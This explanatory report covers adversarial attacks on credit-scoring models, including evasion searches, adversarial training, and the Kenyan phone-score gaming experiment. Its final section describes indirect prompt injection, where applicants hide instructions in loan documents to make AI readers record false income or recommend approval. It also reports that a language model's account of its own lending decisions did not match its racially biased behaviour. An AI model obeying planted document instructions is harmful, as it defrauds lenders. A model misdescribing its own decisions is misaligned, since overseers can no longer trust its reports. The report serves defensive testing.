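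When a payment would take a customer's account below zero, the bank's system decides whether to allow the overdraft. Its approvals take effect automatically, but a bank employee reviews each rejection and can overrule it, so no one checks a wrong approval before the money leaves. The model is a random forest of 500 decision trees with 46 inputs. The bank fitted it to 275,000 past requests, and it had an AUC of 0.88 on 125,000 others.

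The researchers judged that an attacker could alter 16 of the 46 inputs but not the other 30, because either the bank sets them or they summarise a long history. The bank kept its actual inputs confidential, but the researchers give its own rating of how risky a customer is as an example of an input the customer can't change.

### Evasion, poisoning and model copying

The overdraft test is an example of evasion, in which an attacker alters the data that a finished model receives. An attacker could also interfere with the model's training or copy the model.

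| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an application to get a different decision | An idea of which inputs matter; for a precise search, access to the model or many of its answers |
| Poisoning | Gets misleading records into the training data | Influence over loans that the lender will later learn from, and time |
| Model copying | Trains a substitute that imitates the lender's model | Many of the model's answers, or data on similar loans |

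An attack is white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, black-box if they see only its answers, and grey-box if they know something in between. The search by Ghamizi and colleagues was grey-box because it used the list of inputs and the probability the model gave for each request, but not the trees inside the model.

An attacker may copy a model before trying to evade it, so that he can test altered applications without the lender noticing. The quality of the copy depends on what he has to work with. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) sets out ten scenarios, from an attacker who has the model and all its training data to one who has only another lender's public loan data and doesn't know the rules a valid application must meet.

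Poisoning would be slow and expensive for an outsider, who would have to take out loans and then wait a year or more for their outcomes to enter the training data. A lender could check for poisoning by refitting the model without the loans from each branch or broker in turn, to see whether any one source has an unusual effect on decisions about other applicants. The experiments below all concern evasion, so they provide no evidence about how well credit models withstand poisoning.

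### Why attacks on images fail on credit data

Much of the research on evasion began with images. Many image attacks use the model's gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each input, to shift many pixels slightly in whichever direction increases the error. The result is still a valid picture, because each pixel can become a little lighter or darker independently of the others.

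Loan data can't be changed freely. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists four kinds of constraint. Some inputs can't change at all, and others have upper and lower limits. Some must be of a certain type, so an applicant can't have 2.3 credit cards. Inputs also depend on one another, so the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts.

Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,200 of it on her debts, a debt-to-income ratio of 30%. An attack designed for image models might lower the ratio to 25% and leave the other two figures unchanged. The figures are then inconsistent, and a lender that recalculates the ratio will notice. If the attack also raises her income to $4,800, the figures are consistent, but a payslip would still show that the income is false.

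Testers can avoid contradictory inputs by altering only the original fields and then recalculating everything that depends on them. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (Melo, 2023) builds this recalculation into training and tests it on credit-card fraud, where models use many inputs calculated from past transactions.

Ghamizi and colleagues first tried three existing attacks on the bank's model. One targets decision trees. The other two come from image research and need a neural network, so the team ran them on a neural-network copy of the model. The attacks appeared to succeed for 75%, 17% and 80% of the starting requests, respectively, but every altered request broke the rules for a valid request.

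### Verified and self-reported inputs

A model's resistance to evasion depends on which inputs an applicant can change and how strongly the model responds to them. For example, two models might score applicants on their payment record, which a credit bureau confirms, and their stated income, which nobody checks. Both inputs run from 0 to 10, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 60.

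Model A: score = 8 × payment record + 2 × stated income

Model B: score = 2 × payment record + 8 × stated income

An applicant with 5 on both inputs scores 50 under either model, so she needs 10 more points. If a test may alter both inputs, the smallest change that gets her approved (measured as a straight-line distance) is

10 / √(8² + 2²) = 1.21

for both models, and they look equally robust. If only her stated income can change, she must raise it by 10/2 = 5 under Model A, to the very top of the scale, but by only 10/8 = 1.25 under Model B. An applicant with a payment record of 4 and an income of 5 can't pass Model A with any stated income, but she passes Model B by claiming 6.5.

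The lender might still prefer Model B if income predicts repayment well, but would then need to verify income, which would prevent this attack on either model.

### The search for valid overdraft requests

Existing attacks had produced nothing valid, so Ghamizi and colleagues built an evolutionary search called CoEvA2. It starts from a request that the model rightly rejected and creates variants that differ only in the 16 changeable inputs. It favors variants that come closer to obeying the rules, are more likely to be approved, stay close to the original request, and are for larger amounts. It then combines and alters these at random, and repeats the process thousands of times.

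The table gives the percentage of 4,000 starting requests from which each method found a variant of the kind described.

| Method | Obeys the rules | Wins approval | Does both | Does both for over 1,000 currency units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree attack, adapted to the rules | 0.2 | 25.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Search aiming only to obey the rules | 0 | 57.2 | 0 | 0 |
| CoEvA2 without the aim of staying close | 0 | 31.2 | 0 | 0 |
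| CoEvA2 without the aim of a large overdraft | 100 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Full CoEvA2 | 58.9 | 27.1 | 17.2 | 8.45 |

The full search succeeded for about one in 12 starting requests and produced more than 13,000 valid variants. The earlier score of zero therefore meant that the attacks had failed, not that the model was robust. A validator who ran only the standard attacks and discarded the invalid results would have passed the model.

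The 8.45% does not estimate how often a fraudster would succeed. With 40 variants in each of 10,000 rounds, the search could query the model up to 400,000 times about a single request, and no bank would allow an outsider that many queries. But the researchers ran the search only once from each starting request and acknowledged that more searching might find more adversarial inputs.

A "valid" variant is also only one that obeys the rules the researchers wrote down. In the successful searches, the amount requested quickly rose to 100 million currency units, the most the system would authorise. The bank checked many of the altered requests, but a limit tied to each customer's income would presumably have blocked requests this large without any change to the model. The absence of that limit may have been the test's most useful finding for the bank.

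### What retraining achieved

Adversarial training means adding altered records, labelled with the correct decision, to the training data and retraining the model. Ghamizi and colleagues added 4,000 of their altered requests, labelled as rejections. When they then ran CoEvA2 from 4,000 new starting requests, it found no valid request that fooled the retrained model. If the true success rate had still been 0.075%, CoEvA2 would have found none only about one time in 20.

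They concluded that the system had become "immune to our attack". That is a fair description of the attack they used, but the model may not be immune to others. All the successful searches had pushed the amount to the maximum, so the new model may have learned only to reject enormous requests. An attacker who asked for 5,000 might still succeed, and the researchers didn't test a search that aimed for moderate amounts. They also didn't report how accurate the retrained model was on ordinary requests, so we don't know whether retraining reduced that accuracy.

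One suggestion is to run the old and new models side by side and treat a request that only the old model approves as a likely attack. Whether such a request is likely to be an attack depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the old model approves 100,000 requests a month, of which 10 are attacks, and the new model rejects all 10 but also 1% of the honest ones. The bank then has about 1,010 suspicious requests, of which about 1% are attacks. The method could still be worthwhile for large overdrafts, where there are fewer requests to check and more money at stake.

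### Stronger attacks and more models

Evolutionary search is slow. The 4,000 searches at the bank took about 24 days on six processor cores. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) presents attacks for any model whose inputs must satisfy such constraints, and an alternative to retraining as a defence. A lender can add relationships between inputs that a valid record must satisfy, which makes a valid alteration harder to find. In the paper's experiments, this defence worked as well as retraining.

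The Constrained Adaptive Attack, published in 2024, first runs a fast gradient search that respects the constraints and, where that fails, the slower evolutionary search. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on five types of neural network, using LendingClub loans among other data. In the table below, "caught" means the percentage of loans the model should reject that it does reject. The last two columns show results for the same networks after adversarial training.

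| Network | Caught, unaltered | Caught, attacked | Retrained: caught, unaltered | Retrained: caught, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All five networks caught about two-thirds of the bad loans before the attack, so ordinary testing would not have shown a difference between them. Under attack, STG still caught more than half and RLN caught none. An older gradient attack, also designed to satisfy the constraints, had not lowered any of the five networks' detection rates.

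Retraining worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN, barely helped VIME, and ruined the other two models. After retraining, TabNet approved every loan it should have rejected, even when the applications hadn't been altered. A lender can't assume that a defence that worked on one model will work on another, and it should test the retrained model on ordinary applications first.

These figures also leave out good borrowers, so a model that rejected everyone would score 100 in every column. TabTransformer caught more bad loans after retraining even on unaltered data, which could mean that it had improved or just that it had become stricter. Reporting the share of good borrowers approved would show which.

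*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended the comparison to more than 200 models across five uses, including credit scoring. On the LendingClub data, the correlation between accuracy on unaltered records and accuracy on attacked records was only 0.15 for models with ordinary training, but 0.76 for models with adversarial training. Among adversarially trained models, the more accurate model therefore also tends to be more robust.

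The benchmark also covered training with artificial records. No single method of generating them was best for every model. The simplest method, which mixes the inputs of two real records with the same outcome, was often better than far more complex ones.

For models with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that ignore the constraints was unrelated to resistance to attacks that obey them. A lender that used the easier test, which ignores the constraints, to find a model that resists attacks that obey them would do no better than choosing at random among the models tested. Records that break the constraints can still be useful for training. The retraining in the table above used such records and protected two of the five networks well.

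Nearly all of this evidence concerns neural networks, whereas many lenders use scorecards or boosted trees. The rest comes from one model, the bank's random forest.

### The 2026 LendingClub study

Most of these experiments used one family of attack to test a defence. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model against one kind of alteration protects it from another. They used nearly 400,000 LendingClub loans and three types of model: logistic regression, an ordinary neural network, and a transformer (the design behind modern language models) adapted to loan data.

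The researchers tried four ways of altering the inputs. FGSM shifts inputs by a fixed amount, in one step, in the direction that most lowers the predicted risk. PGD does the same in many small steps and gave almost identical results. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. Random corruption sets some values to their minimum or maximum without using the model. All four could alter only inputs that the researchers thought an applicant could change, such as income, card balances and the purpose of the loan.

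The attacks lowered the AUC from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88. Their effect was larger at the models' cut-offs, where the transformer caught 76% of defaulters on unaltered data but 51% under the smallest-change attack. The table gives the transformer's AUC for each combination of training and test.

| Training data | Unaltered | One-step attack | Smallest-change attack | Random corruption |
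|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With one-step attack | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With smallest-change attack | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With random corruption | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With a mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training against either gradient attack did not help against random corruption, or vice versa. A lender that trained and tested its model on the same attack would greatly overestimate the model's protection. Training on the mixture gave the most balanced results, but the mixture contained all the alterations in the test, so the study doesn't show how the model would do against a new one.

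The suspiciously high starting value limits what a lender can learn from the drop from 0.90 to 0.86. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, three neural networks had an AUC of about 0.72 on LendingClub loans. When Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated their study on loans from Prosper, another online lender, their models reached about 0.70. The 0.90 may come from a leak, possibly through the zip-code field. If the attack leaves unchanged an input that reveals much of the answer, altering the other inputs will do little harm. On the Prosper data, the ordinary neural network fell from 0.70 to 0.59 under the one-step attack and to 0.55 under the smallest-change attack, which is not much better than guessing.

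The size of the alterations is also a problem. The one-step attack could change each input by a tenth of its range. Incomes in the raw data run from zero to $8.7 million and average $74,000. The researchers removed some extreme values, but even if the highest remaining income was $300,000, a tenth of the range would be $30,000, or about 40% of the average income. The attacks also changed income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, so the two may have been inconsistent in many altered records. Lenders normally get card balances from credit reports, so an applicant could lower them only by paying off debt.

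### When the alteration gives away the outcome

The transformer's scores of 0.980 and 0.979 are the strangest figures in the table. After training, it ranked borrowers better when they had been trying to deceive it than when they had not. The other two types of model did too, scoring between 0.95 and 0.96 on the attack they had been trained against.

Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the one-step attack shifts inputs by a fixed amount, and that the trained model learns to recognise this shift, which makes altered defaulters easier to identify. Their results suggest a more basic reason: the gradient attacks seem to have altered only the records of borrowers who defaulted. The transformer with ordinary training correctly identified 84.0% of repayers on unaltered data and the same 84.0% under each gradient attack, as would happen if the repayers' records were unchanged. Random corruption,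 which affected everyone, lowered the figure to 80.8%.

The alteration therefore reveals the label. A model that learns to spot it knows that the borrower defaulted, whatever the rest of the record contains. Suppose a model spots the alteration in a share x of defaulters and ranks them as riskier than every repayer, while it ranks everyone else as well as before, with an AUC of 0.90. Then

AUC = x + (1 − x) × 0.90,

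which is 0.95 if x is a half and 0.98 if x is four-fifths. The transformer that trained on the one-step attack caught 94% of the defaulters whose records the attack had altered, but only 68% of defaulters on unaltered data.

Exaggeration would be a less reliable sign of default among real applicants, because people who repay also exaggerate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants will default, and that 30% of both groups overstate their income. A model that predicts default whenever it detects exaggeration would flag 60 defaulters and 240 people who would have repaid.

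Applicants don't know in advance whether they will default, so a fairer test would alter the records of everyone the model rejects, including those who would have repaid, instead of choosing records by outcome. If the AUC of 0.98 then fell back to 0.90 or below, most of the apparent gain would have come from the alterations revealing who defaulted. The overdraft study has the same weakness, because its altered requests all came from customers whom the bank was right to refuse.

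The results for the smallest-change attack are easier to believe because that attack leaves a fainter trace. Training against it brought the transformer's AUC back to 0.907, about the same as on unaltered data, and raised the share of defaulters caught under the attack from 51% to 71%.

### How far these tests resemble fraud

One objection to these tests is that people who cheat lenders overstate their income, leave out a debt or use someone else's identity rather than calculate gradients. Most of them know little about the model. Niewzwaag and colleagues accept that their attacks are stylised and don't account for borrowers' incentives or the lender's checks. The tests also leave out what each change would cost the applicant.

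The objection is right that a success rate such as 8.45% is almost no help in predicting how much fraud a bank will suffer. But a bank can use the same tests to find which decisions depend on data that nobody has checked, even if the simulated fraudster is unrealistic. Hashemi and Fathi (2020), in *PermuteAttack*, argue that sensitivity to small alterations comes from the model itself and should be assessed as part of model risk, even where security is not the concern. If a credit model approves someone because of a small change in stated income, an honest mistake on the form could have the same effect as a lie.

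A lender can use this idea without an elaborate attack. Suppose it approves 2,000 applicants for loans of $10,000. It lowers every stated income by a fifth, recalculates the ratios that depend on income, and runs the model again. If 400 of the approvals disappear, those are the applicants whose income is worth verifying. At $20 each, the checks cost $8,000. If 20 of the 400 had overstated their income, and their true chance of default is 25% instead of the 8% that the lender priced for, their loans would cost

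20 × (0.25 − 0.08) × 60% × $10,000 = $20,400

more than planned. The checks pay for themselves if they catch even half of those 20 people, provided that the documents are genuine.

This simpler test changes one input at a time, so it can miss an applicant who makes small changes to several. A search like CoEvA2 is better at finding these combinations. Both depend on the lender's list of inputs that an applicant can change, so neither will find a weakness in an input that the lender wrongly believes it has verified.

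## A field experiment on gaming phone-based scores in Kenya

The overdraft study sorted inputs by whether an attacker could alter them. Phone habits are harder to sort this way, because anyone can make more calls or send more texts by spending some money and effort. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) describe an experiment in Kenya in which they measured how much money and effort it took to change dozens of habits, then used the results to build a score that is harder to game. The team published revised results in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

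### Why phone scores invite gaming

Digital credit apps make small loans to people who often have no credit file. The apps record how borrowers use their phones and calculate a score from that data. CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion, estimated in 2018 that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding.

Phone habits can predict repayment without causing it. Someone who makes many calls may run a busy shop and have a steady income. If she learns that the app rewards calls and starts calling her cousin every evening, her score rises without any change in her income. Borrowers can learn what the app rewards without seeing the model, by watching how their credit limits change. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

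An out-of-time test on loans made before the score existed can't reveal this weakness, because those borrowers had no reason to game the score. Once borrowers start gaming it, the score itself causes concept drift, much as investors' pricing rules did by changing how subprime lenders behaved.

### Participants, app and payments

The researchers recruited 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Nairobi through the Busara Center, a research organisation. Each participant installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, battery level and location. Every week the app offered a "challenge" with a cash reward.

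In the first stage, some participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, so the researchers could observe their normal habits. Others received a challenge that paid them for one habit at a randomly chosen rate. One challenge paid 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few challenges instead deducted money for each action.

In the second stage, the app paid people for using their phones like a certain type of person, such as a high earner. The researchers knew each participant's income from a survey and set a target payment in proportion to it, up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for roughly the top tenth. The decision rule estimated that payment from phone use alone. Some participants knew only which trait the app was estimating. Others also saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed how much different phone habits would pay.

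### What it costs to change a habit

In the model behind the study, a person changes a habit until the next unit costs as much as it earns. If a change of Δ units costs ½cΔ², the next unit costs about cΔ, so someone who earns w per unit stops at

Δ = w / c.

The researchers set w and observed Δ, so they could estimate c. Paying an extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, whereas paying an extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called then by only 0.5. The first figure has a standard error of 16, so the ratio between the two is very rough, but the incentivised habits, taken together, clearly changed in response to the payments.

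The final estimate of c was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so the tenth extra text costs a participant about 0.35 cents in money and trouble, and the tenth extra call about 4.8 cents. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, presumably because someone else has to make them. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found a change about half as costly as someone at the 10th.

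A lender could ask people to estimate these costs instead of running an experiment. The researchers tried this with 13 experts and 158 online workers, whose answers put c at 3.8 for texts and 5.4 for calls. These estimates are close together, but the measured costs differ by a factor of 14. A rule built on the estimates still achieved about four-fifths of the predicted improvement for the income target, but none for the other target the researchers examined.

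### A robust rule with two inputs

Suppose an app sets credit limits from two unrelated habits, texts and calls. Each borrower is one unit above or below average on each. The right limit is $100, plus or minus $5 for each habit. Half of the borrowers never game the app. The other half value each extra dollar of credit at a dollar, and their gaming costs are c = 0.5 for texts and c = 8 for calls.

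An ordinary rule, fitted before anyone games, gives each habit a weight of $5. The gamers then raise their texts by 5/0.5 = 10 units and their calls by 5/8 = 0.6 units, which raises their limits by about $53. A robust rule takes these responses into account in advance. It minimises the average of

(right limit − limit after gaming)²,

and the best weights turn out to be $1 for texts and $4 for calls, with a base of $98. Gamers now add only two units of texts and half a unit of calls, and gain $4.

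| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Typical error if nobody games | Typical error if half do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $5 | $5 | $0 | $37.6 |
| Ordinary, without texts | $0 | $5 | $5.0 | $5.5 |
| Robust | $1 | $4 | $4.6 | $4.6 |
| Same limit for everyone | $0 | $0 | $7.1 | $7.1 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, which give large misses more weight. The ordinary rule is perfect until people learn it, and then it does much worse than ignoring the phone data. Removing texts works fairly well, but it discards information that the robust rule keeps.

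If every borrower gamed by the same amount, the lender could keep both weights at $5 and lower the base by $53. Most of the error that a robust rule has to correct comes from differences in how much people game, because the lender can't tell someone who naturally texts a lot from someone who does it to game the score. Inputs that are easy to manipulate should get less weight mainly because these differences are larger for them.

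The Kenya data follow the same pattern. The table shows the two rules for income. The researchers limited both rules to three habits so that people could read the formula on a small screen.

| Habit | Cost c | Ordinary weight (cents) | Robust weight (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
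| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The robust rule put almost three-quarters less weight on texts sent, but only about an eighth less on calls. On these estimates, a typical participant would gain about five cents a week by gaming the ordinary rule. The model still predicted that the ordinary rule's error would rise from $3.57 to $3.70 once people knew the formula, so nearly all of that increase must come from a few people who game far more than average.

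### Results with and without disclosure

The next table gives the typical difference, in dollars, between what the app paid and what it should have paid. The pooled results also cover targets such as intelligence, marital status and technical skill.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, formula hidden | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Income, formula shown | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| All targets, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
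| All targets, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Across all targets, showing people the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23% and the robust rule's error by 11%. With its formula shown, the robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than the ordinary rule's error with its formula hidden. When people knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

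The income result is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from 164 weekly observations and a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.495). When the formula was hidden, the robust rule's advantage was about 2% across all targets, which is also uncertain (p = 0.089). A lender that can really keep its formula secret therefore has much less to gain from a robust rule.

Keeping the formula secret did work for a while. When participants saw the formula, about 75% of the estimated changes in their phone habits were in the direction it rewarded. When they knew only the target, the share was 39%, so their guesses about how a high earner or an intelligent person uses a phone were mostly wrong. But each challenge lasted less than a week, and a real borrower has months to experiment and can ask friends what worked for them.

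Phone use was also a weak predictor of income, explaining about 2.6% of the variation. Paying everyone the same amount would therefore have had an error of roughly $3.62, against $3.57 for the ordinary rule when nobody gamed it. The researchers attribute the weak relationship to a small, fairly uniform sample observed for a short time. A lender with a stronger model would lose more accuracy from both gaming and shrinking its weights.

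### Strategic classification and retraining

The theory behind such rules is called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first chooses a rule for accepting people. Contestant knows the rule and can alter his data, with some expense or effort, before Jury classifies him. Jury wants its decisions to be right for Contestant's original data, so it has to choose a rule that will still work after he responds.

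Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal rule when the costs have a simple, "separable" structure. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that in general, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can always find even a locally best rule, one that no small change would improve. This limit matters little for a rule with three inputs but could matter for one with hundreds.

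Many companies instead keep the rule secret and refit it when it stops working. The refits can cycle. Once people game their texting, refitting removes the weight on texts, so people stop gaming it. Texts then become predictive again, and the next refit restores their weight. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues set up to show a large effect, an ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 in use. After a thousand refits, the error still swung between about 1,100 and 8,400, while the robust rule's was 6.9. In simulations based on the Kenya data, refitting came close to the robust rule's performance after about four rounds and then got worse again, though only slightly for income.

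### Gaming a score and becoming a better borrower

The model in the Kenya study assumes that changing an input never changes the outcome. That is reasonable for text messages, but not for paying off a credit card, which a lender should want to encourage. A robust rule that treats paying off a card as gaming would give card balances too little weight.

Some habits could be either gaming or a real improvement in a borrower's ability to repay. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in mobile money accounts was to qualify for larger loans. Those savings can cover a payment in a bad month only if they stay in the account, rather than being moved in before the app checks and out again the next day.

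Past data won't settle which of these is happening, because the question is what saving causes. *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) makes the general point. A lender could find out by running an experiment. Suppose it makes identical loans to 10,000 people and offers a random half of them a small reward for saving. If 500 people default in the unrewarded half and 400 in the rewarded half, saving made people less likely to default. If balances rise and defaults don't fall, the reward only led people to move money around. The loans have to be identical because a larger loan could itself change the chance of default.

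### People who can't afford to game

Scoring rules designed to resist gaming can burden people who find it hard to change how they use their phones. Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose true score is at least 60. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 have true scores from 50 to 59 and 500 have true scores from 60 to 69. In each group, 400 can add ten points by gaming, and 100 can't because they share a phone or can't afford extra calls.

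With a cut-off of 60, the lender wrongly approves 400 people. If it raises the cut-off to 70, it approves only the 400 qualified people who can game the score, so its errors fall to 100. But all 100 errors are rejections of qualified people who didn't game the score, and the other 400 had to waste effort gaming it to get the approval they deserved. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan examined such inequalities in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019).

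One reply is that a naive rule is also unfair to these people, because the lender will pass on the losses from its 400 bad loans, probably in part to honest borrowers. A robust rule also doesn't have to raise a cut-off. In the two-input example, it reduced the gap between a gamer and an otherwise identical non-gamer from $53 to $4.

That reply is only partly convincing, because changing the weights also harms some borrowers. In the example, a borrower who texts a lot and rarely calls deserves a limit of $100, but the robust rule gives her $95 if she doesn't game it. Someone with the opposite habits gets $101. If poorer people text because calls cost more, they lose the most. The main results from Kenya average the errors over all participants, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

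A lender could also choose the rule that minimises the error for whichever group fares worst, an aim called minimax group fairness (*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, 2024). It would give up some overall accuracy in return. Audits, the subject of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), could deter people from inventing an income, but they are less useful against padded phone records because the borrower really did send the texts.

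### From rewards to loans

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they have no data on defaults. The experiment is good evidence that people game a formula they can see and that measuring how hard each habit is to change helps limit the damage. It's weaker evidence about how much a lender would save.

In an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they chose the targets partly because the ordinary and robust rules for them differed enough, and that such targets may be unusually sensitive to gaming. The 11% advantage is therefore probably larger than it would be for a target chosen at random, and nobody knows how large it would be for loan default.

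The incentives also differ, because participants kept their rewards, whereas borrowers have to repay their loans. An honest borrower may not think an extra $5 of credit is worth a week of extra texting, but someone who never intends to repay gains the whole $5. Gaming could then be concentrated among the worst borrowers, which would make it more harmful than in the experiment. Rewards in the experiment also rose smoothly with the score, while lenders often use a cut-off, which gives people just below it a strong reason to game the score and people far above it none.

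The estimated costs of gaming the score may not hold over time or for other people. If calls became cheaper, they would be easier to game, and a fraudster with 30 SIM cards faces quite different costs from a volunteer in Nairobi. Lenders also use far more than three inputs, often in models where the effect of one behavior on the score depends on the others.

A digital lender could still copy the first stage of the experiment before releasing a model, because paying a random sample of customers to change particular habits takes weeks and requires no loan outcomes. It could then randomly assign new applicants to the ordinary or the robust rule and compare profits as well as defaults, since a rule could reduce defaults by refusing more people. If the loans last a month, the first results would arrive soon afterwards, but they would probably understate the benefit of the robust rule because few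 borrowers would have learned to game the ordinary one by then.

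## Red-teaming language models that read loan files

Many lenders ask applicants for payslips, bank statements and property documents. Employees used to read these files, but some lenders now give part of the work to language models, which process and produce text, or to multimodal models, which also process images. This gives a dishonest applicant a new way to influence the decision, because a document can contain text that the model follows as an instruction.

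### Where models read loan documents

The US mortgage lender Rocket was extracting data from documents automatically by early 2024. It claimed its computer-vision models identified close to 70% of the more than 1.5 million documents it received each month (Inman, 2024). Software processed close to 90% of 4.3 million data points from documents such as bank statements and W-2s (annual US wage statements), leaving roughly 430,000 for employees.

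In November 2025 Paul Gu said that Upstart had begun using multimodal AI "to do the work of human document reviewers in real time" for home-equity lines of credit, which let people borrow repeatedly against their homes. Upstart's automatic approvals of home loans had risen from under 1% in June to about 20% in October, but most of that rise probably had other causes, because Gu described document review as the next step. In 2026 he said Upstart could close a home-equity line in six days, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch*.

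Rocket has gone further since 2024. In late February 2026 it launched mortgage preapproval letters that need no loan officer, and by May these made up 10% of its preapprovals. On its earnings call, Rocket Companies (2026) listed "AI underwriting agents" among the tools it runs at scale, without specifying which documents the agents read. *Rocket Taps AWS Automation to Boost Processing Times* (Dohnert, 2026) reports that in April Rocket's affiliate Rocket Close tested a system with Amazon Web Services for extracting data from complex mortgage documents. National Mortgage Professional's *New AI Workflow Cuts Mortgage Document Processing To Minutes* describes a similar use of language models to identify mortgage documents and extract their contents.

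Most of these claims come from companies promoting their own products, and the companies rarely say what the model is allowed to decide. A model that copies an income figure into a form for an employee to check can do much less damage than one whose recommendation approves a loan.

### Documents that contain instructions

A language model receives the lender's instructions and the applicant's documents as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should follow. It may therefore follow a sentence in a bank statement that tells it how to decide the application, even though an employee who found that sentence would report it as fraud. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions directly to the model, for instance in a chat window.

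In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding concealed instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research preprints. A loan applicant could hide similar instructions in a loan file to try to make the model record a higher income, skip a check or recommend approval.

Forged documents are an older problem, but image generators have made them cheap to produce. These tools also make it easier to support a synthetic identity, a borrower that a fraudster invents by combining real and false details. A model that reads a forged payslip perfectly will still record a false income. Checking the income with the employer can catch the forgery, but it doesn't stop a hidden instruction from changing another part of the decision.

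| Class of attack | What reaches the model | What the lender should test |
|---|---|---|
| False or altered document | Convincing but wrong facts | Whether it checks the facts with a source outside the file |
| Synthetic identity | A consistent file for a person who doesn't exist | Whether it confirms the identity independently |
| Hidden instructions | Text that the model may follow | Whether the text changes the record or the decision |
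| Conflicting content | Figures that a person and a model may read differently | Whether the model reports the conflict |
| Data theft | Requests for the lender's rules or other customers' data | What the model can look up and disclose |

Unlike the researchers in the overdraft study, who altered the numbers that went into the model, the attacker here alters the documents from which the lender gets its numbers.

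Official figures on identity and document fraud are too broad to show how often it deceives lenders. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, found that about 1.6 million of the reports financial firms filed in 2021, or 42%, concerned identity-related suspicious activity, worth $212 billion. But the $212 billion covers suspicious transactions of every kind, many of which caused no loss, and it predates today's image generators. In November 2024 FinCEN warned that reports of suspected deepfakes, including fake identity documents, had been increasing since 2023.

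### Audits of mortgage decisions

The best public experiments on language models in lending tested for racial bias. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each by combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

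The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and its suggested rates were 0.35 points higher. A rise of 61 points in the credit score increased approvals by 4.3 points, so labelling an applicant as Black had the same effect as lowering the score by

61 × 8.5/4.3 = 121 points.

The paper's introduction gives a smaller equivalent, 52 points. The gaps were wider for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.47 percentage points in the interest rate. The rate gap would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years on an average loan. The team found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and also when a name or a city was the only signal of race.

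GPT-4 Turbo would have looked promising in an accuracy test. Without the applicant's race, its suggested rates correlated strongly with those of real lenders and helped predict late payments. Asking the model about its own behaviour would have been no better as a test, because its replies described a process that relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics.

Bowen and colleagues then added a sentence telling the model to "use no bias". The 8.5-point approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. This suggests a danger, because a few words from an applicant might also change decisions. The study did not test this, since the models received typed figures and no documents.

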